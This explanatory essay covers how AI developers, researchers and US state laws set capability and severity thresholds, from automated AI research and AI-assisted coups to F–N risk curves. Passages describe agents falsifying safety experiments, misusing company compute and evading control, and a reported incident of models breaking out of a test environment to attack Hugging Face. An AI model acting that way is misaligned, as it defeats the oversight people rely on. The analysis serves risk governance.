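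Developers track how far AI can automate AI research because this is easier to measure than the ability to take control from humanity. The connection to takeover is indirect: systems that do most of a company's research could quickly produce much more capable successors, and could interfere with the work meant to keep those successors safe. OpenAI lists loss of human control over the AI system among the risks of its Critical level for self-improvement.

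*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) defines two thresholds that came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. A developer reaches the lower threshold when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. At that point, the agents could falsify safety experiments or use the company's computers for their own research. By then, developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems and be able to detect serious misuse of computing power.

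To meet the higher threshold, AI agents must be able to rapidly improve AI systems until those systems could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They must do this with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By then, developers should promptly tell their governments about newly discovered catastrophic risks, and secure their software against theft by well-resourced attackers and by the AI systems themselves. Clymer and colleagues stress that AI agents may never reach this threshold, because software improvements alone may not produce such rapid gains.

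Their thresholds and those of the companies differ in what they measure.

| Threshold | Ability | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, lower | Agents are worth more than half the technical staff | None |
| Clymer and colleagues, higher | Agents can reach catastrophic capabilities with help from only a handful of people | Within about a year |
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None |
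| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist | Or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic, automated research | Can replace all research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five | Or twice the expected rate of progress, plausibly because of automation |

On speed alone, Anthropic's threshold is likely to come first, because it requires a doubling rather than a fivefold increase. A doubling is still a large change. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, the gain in a year would be 81-fold. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it means the rate of progress in AI capabilities. It explained that readers had pointed out that the earlier wording could also mean researchers' productivity, which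 can double without doubling progress.

A speed test can also give a late warning. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm a fivefold speed-up, its models would by then have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. The company calls the speed test a lagging indicator and pairs it with the "superhuman research-scientist" test, which could give an earlier warning. But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework gives no clear criterion for "superhuman", even though AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks. It also notes that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, while OpenAI's report on the model lists no outside evaluator for self-improvement.

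It can also be hard to tell why progress has sped up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). He thinks AI may help find improvements in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, as early as 2027. Anthropic counts a doubling only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it, so people who agree on the speed of progress could still disagree about whether a developer had reached the threshold.

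Even a perfect measure of automated research would not reliably show whether a system could take control. A system might do excellent research but be unable to escape its sandbox, while one that is mediocre at research might be very good at manipulating officials. The larger problem is that speeding up AI research takes many of the same skills as alignment research. If OpenAI's halt at the Critical level came before AI systems could do top-level safety research, it would rule out much of the labour that the sweet spot is supposed to provide.

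### When a small group takes power with AI

A person, such as a general, a head of government or the chief executive of an AI company, could also use AI systems to seize power. This would be misuse, but most of humanity would still lose control over its future, as in an AI takeover. Someone who wants to seize power normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and engineers, who may refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would weaken this protection and might also help the new rulers stay in power.

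Counting AI-assisted coups as a danger can lower the upper limit. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of taking power on its own, but raises a general's chance of a successful coup from 1 to 5 percent (the figures are invented). With a tolerance of 1 percent, the model is safe if only AI takeover counts, but dangerous if assisted coups count too, since it adds four percentage points. A system in Carlsmith's sweet spot might therefore still be a very effective tool for a dictator.

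A perfectly obedient AI would never seize power for itself, but its obedience would make a coup by its owner easier, because it would help with one if ordered to. To prevent a coup, it would have to refuse some orders even from the people who control it. Vetting customers and securing the model against theft wouldn't be enough, because the people in charge of both might be the plotters.

Under its threshold for automated research, Anthropic's policy recommends that developers show that even malicious employees with the highest access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. But the standard for insiders is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic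 doesn't commit to meeting it regardless of what its competitors do.

Some controls would work against both people and AI systems. The monitoring that Clymer and colleagues recommend could reveal an unauthorised training run whether an AI agent or a rogue employee started it. It would do less to stop a chief executive who can authorise the run. They also propose that developers report dangerous capabilities to their governments, which could help in that case, but not if the people trying to seize power already run the government.

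## Danger as a relation between a model and its surroundings

Every limit described so far depends partly on the precautions people take. OpenAI released a model at its Critical level for cyber because it trusted its safeguards, and better software security could bring a model back within the takeover limit. Some researchers go further and argue that no level of capability is dangerous in itself, because the danger also depends on who uses the model, for what, and against what defences.

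A flood's danger also depends on its surroundings. After Hurricane Katrina broke the levees in New Orleans, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* points out that run-down public services and crumbling infrastructure also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. The same storm would probably have killed fewer people in a better-prepared city. The essay draws on the researcher Roel Dobbe, who thinks it is a mistake to treat safety as a property "of" an AI system.

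### Narayanan and Kapoor against O'Keefe

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They say that whether an output is harmful usually depends on what someone does with it. A phishing email, for example, may only tell an employee about a deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model has no access to. The model therefore can't distinguish a scammer's request from a marketer's, and it can avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that changes to the model alone cannot make it safe, and that the main defences against misuse have to be elsewhere, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

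They find the same pattern in disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

Even a more capable model may still fail to work out what its user is up to, because an attacker chooses what the model sees and can split an attack into innocent-looking tasks. The model could judge better if it had access to the user's messages and files. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would reduce safety, because it breaks the security rule of giving each program only the access it needs, and the model could then leak the data.

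Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it. He thinks finding the best place to intervene takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either option are unhelpful.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor see some use in training models to refuse, and they make exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They first listed sexual images made without a person's consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the person consented. They still thought it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because this restricts honest users much less than blocking all emails would.

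That correction concedes much to O'Keefe, because it means weighing the Misuse-Use Tradeoff separately for each kind of request. Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests for a persuasive email to a named employee, and 100 of them come from swindlers (the figures are invented). If the model can't tell the requests apart, refusing them all turns away 999 honest users for every swindler. For a request that few honest people make and that could help someone kill thousands, refusing may do more good than harm.

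The remaining disagreement is about how often a model's danger depends on its surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that to be *sure* of not helping a bioterrorist, a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering. This is true, but a filter that stops most dangerous requests and few others can still reduce the risk. Their argument is therefore strong for phishing and weaker for weapons of mass destruction. They also say it applies less to accidents and other failures than to misuse.

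### Describing the surroundings

If danger depends on a model's surroundings, anyone setting a limit on capability has to describe those surroundings. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) divides the route to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI safety measures act on the first two stages. The paper covers the other three, where society can *avoid* the dangerous use, *defend* against it, or *remedy* the damage.

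In the phishing case, a company could avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It could defend itself by training staff and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. It could prepare a remedy by keeping some false documents on its servers, so a thief can't rely on what he steals.

The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the company halves all three numbers, the expected loss falls to $1.25 million, an eighth of what it was, although the criminals still have the same model.

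Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a supplement to limits on models, and they expect it to matter more as training gets cheaper. The computing power used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million at least, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule that restricts every model above a fixed capability would eventually apply to very small organisations, and perhaps to individuals. Society has to adapt before then, in an interval that the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the "adaptation buffer".

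*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how well prepared a country is. It borrows from research on how communities withstand disasters and sorts the indicators into three groups.

| | What it covers | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely | Reliance on digital services | Population health and density; presence of terrorist groups |
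| Coping capacity | Means of responding just after a shock | How widely organisations install security updates; number of security professionals | Emergency plans; stockpiles of medicines |
| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce the risk over years | Training of new specialists; standards for critical infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data. They found some gaps, such as in medical stockpiles and in the government's own cybersecurity, but produced no overall score. They could not say whether Australia was prepared enough because they had no agreed standard or results from other countries to compare it with. They also found no cybersecurity index with usable detail. The framework can therefore help a government decide what to fix, but developers can't yet use it to judge how much more capable a model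 could safely be in a well-prepared country.

Safety engineers have dealt with the same problem for decades. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts "upstream" work, which examines what a general-purpose model can do, with "downstream" work, which examines a product where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. The same robot therefore needs a separate "safety case" for each building, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment.

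McDermid and colleagues doubt that anyone can assess the risk of an ability apart from its use. A model that can obtain its own computing power might use it to search for signs of cancer or to draw cats. But downstream methods are hard to apply to a model with no defined environment. One car-industry standard lets engineers analyse a component without knowing where it will be used. One of the three researchers had advised on an electric motor that might drive a single wheel or a whole axle, and they found that covering every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor. A developer might have to state the surroundings it assumes and treat its safety judgement as invalid anywhere else.

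### One model released in two places

Some of the best evidence for the relational view comes from cybersecurity. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools called fuzzers have for years found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone can download fuzzers, yet they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. An ability can therefore be superhuman, useful to criminals and open to all without making the world less safe. The comparison with current AI is imperfect because a person must turn the flaws a fuzzer finds into attacks, while a model at OpenAI's Critical level can both find the flaws and carry out the attacks.

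How quickly people repair their software makes a large difference. Suppose a model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, and the manufacturer publishes an update. Until a hospital installs it, attackers using the same model have a chance *h* of breaking in each day. If installation takes *T* days, the chance of a break-in before then is

1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

The table gives the expected number of break-ins per 1,000 hospitals for four invented models.

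| Model | Daily chance of a break-in | Hospitals update in 5 days | Hospitals update in 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.05 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.5 | 36 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5 | 306 |
| 4 | 1% | 49 | 974 |

If people will accept ten break-ins per 1,000 hospitals, the upper limit is model 3 where updates take five days and model 1 where they take a year. Testing model 3 in isolation would give the same result in both places, even though it is safe where updates take five days and disastrous where they take a year. Releasing model 3 could also shorten the delay, if hospitals use it to test updates before installing them. That would help less where the delay comes from old equipment the manufacturer no longer supports.

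Even a few days may be too long to wait for an update. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* describes an investigation by the security firm GreyNoise into an AI-assisted attack on PaperCut, a printer-management program. The attacker started work four days after the public warning about a flaw and broke into the first victim less than four hours later. GreyNoise eventually identified 395 affected organisations in 48 countries, but the attacker gained the highest level of access at only 12 of them, and a firewall blocked at least one attempt. The relevant surroundings therefore include both how quickly updates arrive and how much an intruder can reach before they do.

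### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom gave an earlier, much darker version of the relational argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

"By default" refers to the state of the world. Bostrom describes a "semi-anarchic default condition" with three features: states have limited means of preventing crimes, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. If one person in a million would use such a bomb, a world of eight billion people would contain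 8,000 such people. Civilisation's survival would depend on the police stopping nearly all of them in time.

Bostrom agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that a technology's danger depends on the world that receives it. Narayanan and Kapoor want many separate defences, in hospitals, software companies and DNA suppliers, and oppose keeping powerful AI in few hands. But Bostrom thinks the only adequate defence against some technologies might be extensive surveillance and much stronger global governance, which could themselves enable tyranny. A relational definition therefore doesn't by itself favour a high limit. A model is dangerous for practical purposes if it would be safe only in surroundings that nobody can build or that nobody should want.

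Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, which is scarce enough for governments to control. They estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions gain little time unless governments keep tightening them. This is a serious objection to relying on restrictions, but it doesn't show that resilience will be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk during the transition.

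### The least prepared country

A robot maker can choose to sell to factories but not to care homes, whereas a model that anyone can download reaches every country at once, including those where updates take a year. If the limit has to protect each country separately, it can be no higher than what is safe in the least prepared one. In the hospital example, the limit would be model 1, and well-prepared countries would have to give up models 2 and 3.

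Averaging across countries gives a higher limit. Suppose the world has 10,000 hospitals, and 500 of them are in countries where updates take a year. Model 2 would cause about 23 break-ins, well under ten per 1,000 hospitals, so it would count as safe. But about 18 of the 23 would be at the 500 hospitals with slow updates. Whether that is acceptable is a question of fairness, which we can't settle by measuring the model.

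One writer on AI governance argues that better defences in the countries that build AI do not justify careless release elsewhere, because resilience depends on hospitals, sanitation, engineers, trusted institutions and good contacts at AI companies, which many developing countries do not have enough of. If an attack shut down the power grid in a region with few electrical engineers, repairs would take much longer. Some defences are easy to copy, as airports around the world copied security checks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the writer could think of none that would be enough against the worst attacks. Poor countries could also buy protection from foreign companies, but they would then depend on those companies.

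The writer calls these beliefs tentative, and they need qualifying. "The developing world" includes both India and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which differ enormously in their ability to adapt. A poor country is also not necessarily the one that sets the limit, because in some places so few people may have the skills to misuse AI that the local threat is close to zero, however weak the defences are.

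There is some evidence that misuse already reaches such places. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026), a September report by Anthropic on malicious uses of Claude included cases involving Kenya, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan and Mali. The institute thinks African countries are especially exposed because digital literacy is relatively low and regulation lags behind the spread of AI. The argument depends on the same attacks doing more damage there than in richer countries, and a handful of cases can't show whether they do.

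Even if a developer keeps the model on its own servers, withholding it from unprepared countries would do little to protect them from cyberattacks, because the attacker needn't live in the same country as the victim. A criminal in a country with access could still attack a hospital in one without it, and the hospital's staff couldn't use the model to find the flaw first. Shared defences look more promising. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together. If better-prepared countries helped the slowest hospitals to update within five days, the limit in the example would rise to model 3 everywhere.

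### Systems that change their surroundings

In all these examples, people decide the model's surroundings and the model operates within them, but a sufficiently capable agent could change its surroundings. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that in the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment before they attacked Hugging Face. Any argument that the models were safe in a sealed environment stopped applying once they broke out.

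The formal definition of the upper edge holds the surroundings *E* fixed while capability *c* rises. But a system that can disable monitoring, steal passwords or persuade officials to relax a rule can change its surroundings, so *E* depends on *c*. Stronger defences may still help, though people can no longer assess them separately from the system they are meant to contain.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences outside the model to protect against misaligned AI too, since secure infrastructure is harder for both people and AI to attack. They also think companies will give a system important powers only after it has behaved well in less important roles. Both points are reasonable for systems that remain weaker than the institutions around them. Bostrom's warning about systems that behave well only while they are weak applies to the second point, though Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception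 as an engineering problem and note that AI can also help detect it.

They acknowledge that their approach could backfire if they are wrong about superintelligence. Encouraging open-source AI would spread defensive tools widely, which helps if people remain the main threat, but it could also release a system that nobody can control. A system able to defeat any defences people could realistically build would be in Carlsmith's "spicy zone", where safety depends on the system's motives, and motives are much closer to a property of the model.

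## How severe a harm has to be to count

A system able to take control from humanity counts as dangerous wherever the severity threshold is set, because few harms could be larger. For misuse and accidents, the threshold matters a great deal. A model that could help someone poison the guests at a wedding, but not a city's water supply, is dangerous if the threshold is 50 deaths but safe if it is thousands.

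### The levels in law and company policy

California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of California's law, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evades the control of its developer or user.

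The same definition appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, effective 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted definition virtually identical to the other two.

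California and New York both started with a higher figure. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 that required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's original law required 100 or more.

Smaller details of the wording also affect what counts. If thieves used a model to take $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, the losses would total $2 billion, but a court might treat the thefts as 200,000 separate incidents. New York's law does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage, however large. All three states exclude information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model these laws cover. A developer can therefore excuse its model's answer if a library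 book contains much the same information, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot.

The higher of OpenAI's two severity levels, set out in its Preparedness Framework, starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI chose this high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and notes that its other safety measures cover many smaller harms. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the same dollar figure but referred only to the severe harm or death of "many individuals".

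OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophe differently. Unlike the states' threshold, the lower one mentions deaths but not serious injuries. An attack that killed 20 people and maimed 200 would meet the states' threshold without reaching 50 deaths. OpenAI gives its threshold only as one example of what the framework covers, so it might count such an attack anyway.

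Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, described catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company has since proposed that federal law use the states' much lower threshold. Owen Dahlkamp of Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing a draft bill to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the bill represents proposals the company had published earlier in the year.

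| Text | People | Money | Required likelihood | What the level is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | Published safety plans and risk assessments |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | Published safety plans and risk assessments |
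| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | Published safety plans and risk assessments, with outside audits |
| Draft federal bill | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable, imminent" | Blocking a model's release or use |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
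| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure | Safeguards before release, or a halt to development |
| Anthropic, first policy (2023) | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure | Stricter protections, or a pause |

The draft bill uses the same threshold as the states, but for a different purpose. In California, the figure of 50 determines which dangers a developer must plan for and write about, and the developer still decides whether to release the model. Under the draft, it would determine whether the government could stop the release. A threshold low enough for requiring plans may be too high for stopping releases, because the government couldn't act on any smaller harm.

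None of these texts gives a number for how likely the harm has to be.

### How far the severity level moves the upper edge

A simple model shows why that number matters. Suppose the weakest system, at step 0, causes one harmful event every 10,000 years on average, and each further step of capability doubles the rate. Suppose also that the share of events that kill more than *S* people is 1/*S*, so one event in 50 kills more than 50 people. At step *c*, the expected number of such events per year is then

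*R* = 0.0001 × 2<sup>*c*</sup> / *S*.

For rates this low, *R* is almost the same as the yearly probability. The upper edge is the step at which *R* reaches the tolerance *t*:

*U* = log₂(10,000 × *t* × *S*).

| Harm that counts | Tolerated probability per year | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths | 1 in 5,000 | Step 6.6 |
| More than 5,000 deaths | 1 in 5,000 | Step 13.3 |
| More than 5,000 deaths | 1 in 500,000 | Step 6.6 |
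| More than 5,000 deaths | 1 in 50 million | Step 0 |

The upper edge depends on the risk tolerance as well as the severity level. If the tolerance stays fixed, raising the severity level from 50 deaths to 5,000 raises the edge by about 6.6 steps, which is more than three years of progress if developers need six months for each step. But people usually tolerate larger disasters less often. If they also cut the tolerance a hundredfold, the edge stays where it was, and if they cut it ten-thousandfold, the edge falls by about 6.6 steps.

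The states' phrase "foreseeable and material" leaves the tolerance for risk almost entirely open. One company might consider a yearly risk of 1 in 100 material, while another might set the threshold at 1 in 100,000. In this model, their upper edges would be ten steps apart. The difference between the states' 50 people and OpenAI's "thousands", read as 2,000, moves the edge by only 5.3 steps, and the change from 100 to 50 people in California and New York moves it by one.

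The gap between OpenAI's high bar and the states' level is larger for money than for deaths. If financial losses follow the same pattern as deaths, going from $1 billion to $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean, raises the edge by 7.6 steps. This matters most for cyberattacks, which can be extremely expensive without killing anyone.

The size of these shifts depends on how quickly larger events become rarer. If the share of events above *S* fell only in inverse proportion to the square root of *S*, going from 50 deaths to 5,000 would raise the edge by 3.3 steps instead of 6.6. For takeover, the severity level hardly matters, since nearly every successful takeover would exceed any level a law might set.

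### How other industries pair deaths with a frequency

Engineers who assess dams, chemical plants and railways avoid this problem by plotting an F–N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows how often per year the engineers expect an accident that kills at least *N* people. A regulator draws a line on the same chart, and the risk is unacceptable if any part of the curve rises above it.

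Britain's Health and Safety Executive gave one such point in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. The first pair of figures in the table above comes from this criterion. The regulator based it on the risk society had been prepared to accept from the industrial plants around Canvey Island, in the Thames Estuary.

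A criterion set at a single death toll can miss a danger that a criterion covering a range of tolls would identify. Suppose a plant is expected to have an accident that kills at least 50 people once in 10,000 years, and one that kills at least 500 once in 20,000 years. It passes the British test, which allows accidents that kill at least 50 people up to once in 5,000 years. If the regulator extended the criterion in proportion, accidents that kill at least 500 would be tolerable only once in 50,000 years, and the plant would fail.

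Regulators also have to choose how steep the line should be. Under Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites, an accident that kills ten people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 no more than once in 10 million. An accident that kills ten times as many people should therefore be a hundred times rarer. If a regulator kept the British point but used the Dutch slope, the tolerated frequency would be 10,000 times lower for 5,000 deaths than for 50, which would put the upper edge in the AI example at step 0. If the tolerated frequency fell only tenfold for each tenfold increase in deaths, the edge would stay at step 6.6. A regulator who uses a whole line doesn't have to choose one severity level, because the model must satisfy the line at every number of deaths.

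Such a line is harder to apply to AI. The British criterion applies to a single industrial site, whereas one AI model may operate in every country. If a regulator allowed each of 20 models a risk of 1 in 5,000 per year, the total would be about 1 in 250. Engineers also estimate a plant's risk from long records of failed valves and pumps, and AI has no comparably long records.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, compared the emergency powers in Anthropic's draft bill to those used for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that people can weigh the harms of ordinary dangers against their benefits, while mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. This is a good reason to use a steep line, with an extremely low tolerance for permanent loss of control,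 but not to leave the tolerance unstated.

### Proposals to state a tolerance for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest that a tolerance for AI might be a rule stating, for example, that an AI system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They leave both figures blank. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable.

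Their example limits the increase in risk, whereas the British criterion limits the total risk from a plant. The two limits can lead to different conclusions. If criminals already have a 3 percent chance per year of causing $1 billion in damage, a model that raises it to 3.1 percent adds little risk, but the total is far above what a chemical plant would be allowed. A limit on increases also needs a fixed baseline, as uplift does, because small increases can add up.

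At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Raman, Madkour and colleagues, offers suggestions for eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to deception, discrimination and economic disruption. Because data are scarce and AI changes quickly, the paper advises aiming for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", with a margin of safety.

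That range of risks is much wider than the one in the state laws, and some of those risks do not fit on an F–N curve. A hiring system that discriminates against thousands of applicants does serious harm without killing anyone, so a regulator would need a different measure of its severity.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes part of what such a rule requires. The company says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and adds safety margins before accepting the remaining risk. But neither this framework nor its Preparedness Framework gives a figure for the probability OpenAI accepts. If OpenAI published one, outsiders could check whether its decisions were consistent, even if they doubted its estimates.

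### Whether the level should be low or high

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) jokes that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage apparently wouldn't be a problem. Any fixed threshold excludes harms just below it, so the same joke could be made about a limit of ten deaths.

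A better argument for setting the level low is that smaller disasters can serve as warnings. In the simple model above, 100 events kill more than 50 people for every one that kills more than 5,000. A government that counted only the largest events would ignore 99 of those 100, and the first one it acted on might be impossible to recover from.

Even the states' level may be too high for this purpose. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that none of the recent incidents caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in damage. thezvi argues that the Hugging Face break-in therefore wouldn't have met the draft's threshold, and that any reasonable person would still agree that OpenAI should have had to report it.

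Cimino replied to critics that Anthropic had taken the figures directly from California's law, and that they wouldn't remove a company's liability or the government's other powers. He conceded that it is "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". He also said the draft requires a developer to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. If he is right, thezvi's complaint holds for the power to block a model but not for reporting.

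The argument for a high severity level is that a low one can rule out systems that do far more good than harm. Suppose an AI system helps run a national power grid and prevents 200 deaths a year, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a blackout that kills 60 people. That risk adds an average of 0.06 deaths a year. If the severity level is 50 deaths and the tolerance is 1 in 5,000 a year, the system exceeds the limit because the blackout counts and is too likely. If the level is 5,000 deaths, the system is well within the limit because the blackout is too small to count.

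A low severity threshold also means that developers must apply safeguards to more models, which can be expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent. That overhead is much easier to justify for a model that could help someone start a pandemic than for one whose worst plausible failure is a local power cut.

These arguments are partly about different decisions, whether to report an incident and whether to block a system. A report to the government takes no useful system away from anyone, so reporting can start at a much lower level of harm than blocking. The state laws already require developers to report a loss of control that injures even one person, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But if nobody is hurt, developers must report an escape only if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls, in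 a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So a break-in by a model that deceived nobody could go unreported, even if it was an excellent warning.

The disagreement is harder to resolve for blocking. A low severity level with a generous tolerance would allow the power-grid system but stop a model likely to kill 60 people, whereas a high level would allow both. This favours a low level, provided the law also states the tolerance, which the draft does not.

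### Data that would narrow the dispute

The most useful data would show how often AI incidents of different sizes occur. For each incident, researchers would need the number of deaths and injuries, the financial cost, the model involved and its number of users. With records of 25 comparable incidents, they could estimate to within about 20 percent how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger. If the simple model were right, they could then estimate that increasing the threshold from 50 deaths to 5,000 raises the upper edge by roughly 5.3 to 8 steps. With 100 incidents, the range would narrow to about 6 to 7.3.

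The state laws will produce some of this information. California must publish a yearly summary of reported incidents from 2027, and New York from 2028. But the summaries will combine and anonymise the reports, so readers may not be able to tell how large each incident was. California's Department of Technology must also review several of the law's definitions every year, including what counts as a frontier model, but it is not required to review the severity level.

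Researchers would also need to know why small incidents stayed small. If a hospital lost one day's records because an alert employee disconnected the network, the same fault might have shut down a hundred hospitals elsewhere, so small incidents of this kind are good evidence about large ones. But if a much larger disaster would require an ability that the model lacked, such as deceiving a government for months, no number of lost records would show how likely that disaster was.

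## Whether securing the weights and restricting access raises the limit

A harm that is severe enough to count may still be too unlikely to matter if few of the people who want to cause it can use the model. A developer can therefore raise the misuse limit, without changing the model's abilities, by keeping the weights secret, screening requests, and giving the full model only to people it has vetted.

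In the earlier example, 1,000 would-be attackers each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of success per year, and an AI model raised this to 1 in 10,000. If all of them can use the model, the expected number of attacks is 0.1 a year. Suppose instead that safeguards stop 95 percent of them from getting useful help. The 50 who still get help account for 0.005 expected attacks a year, and the other 950 account for 0.0095. The total is 0.0145, only 0.0045 more than the 0.01 expected without the model.

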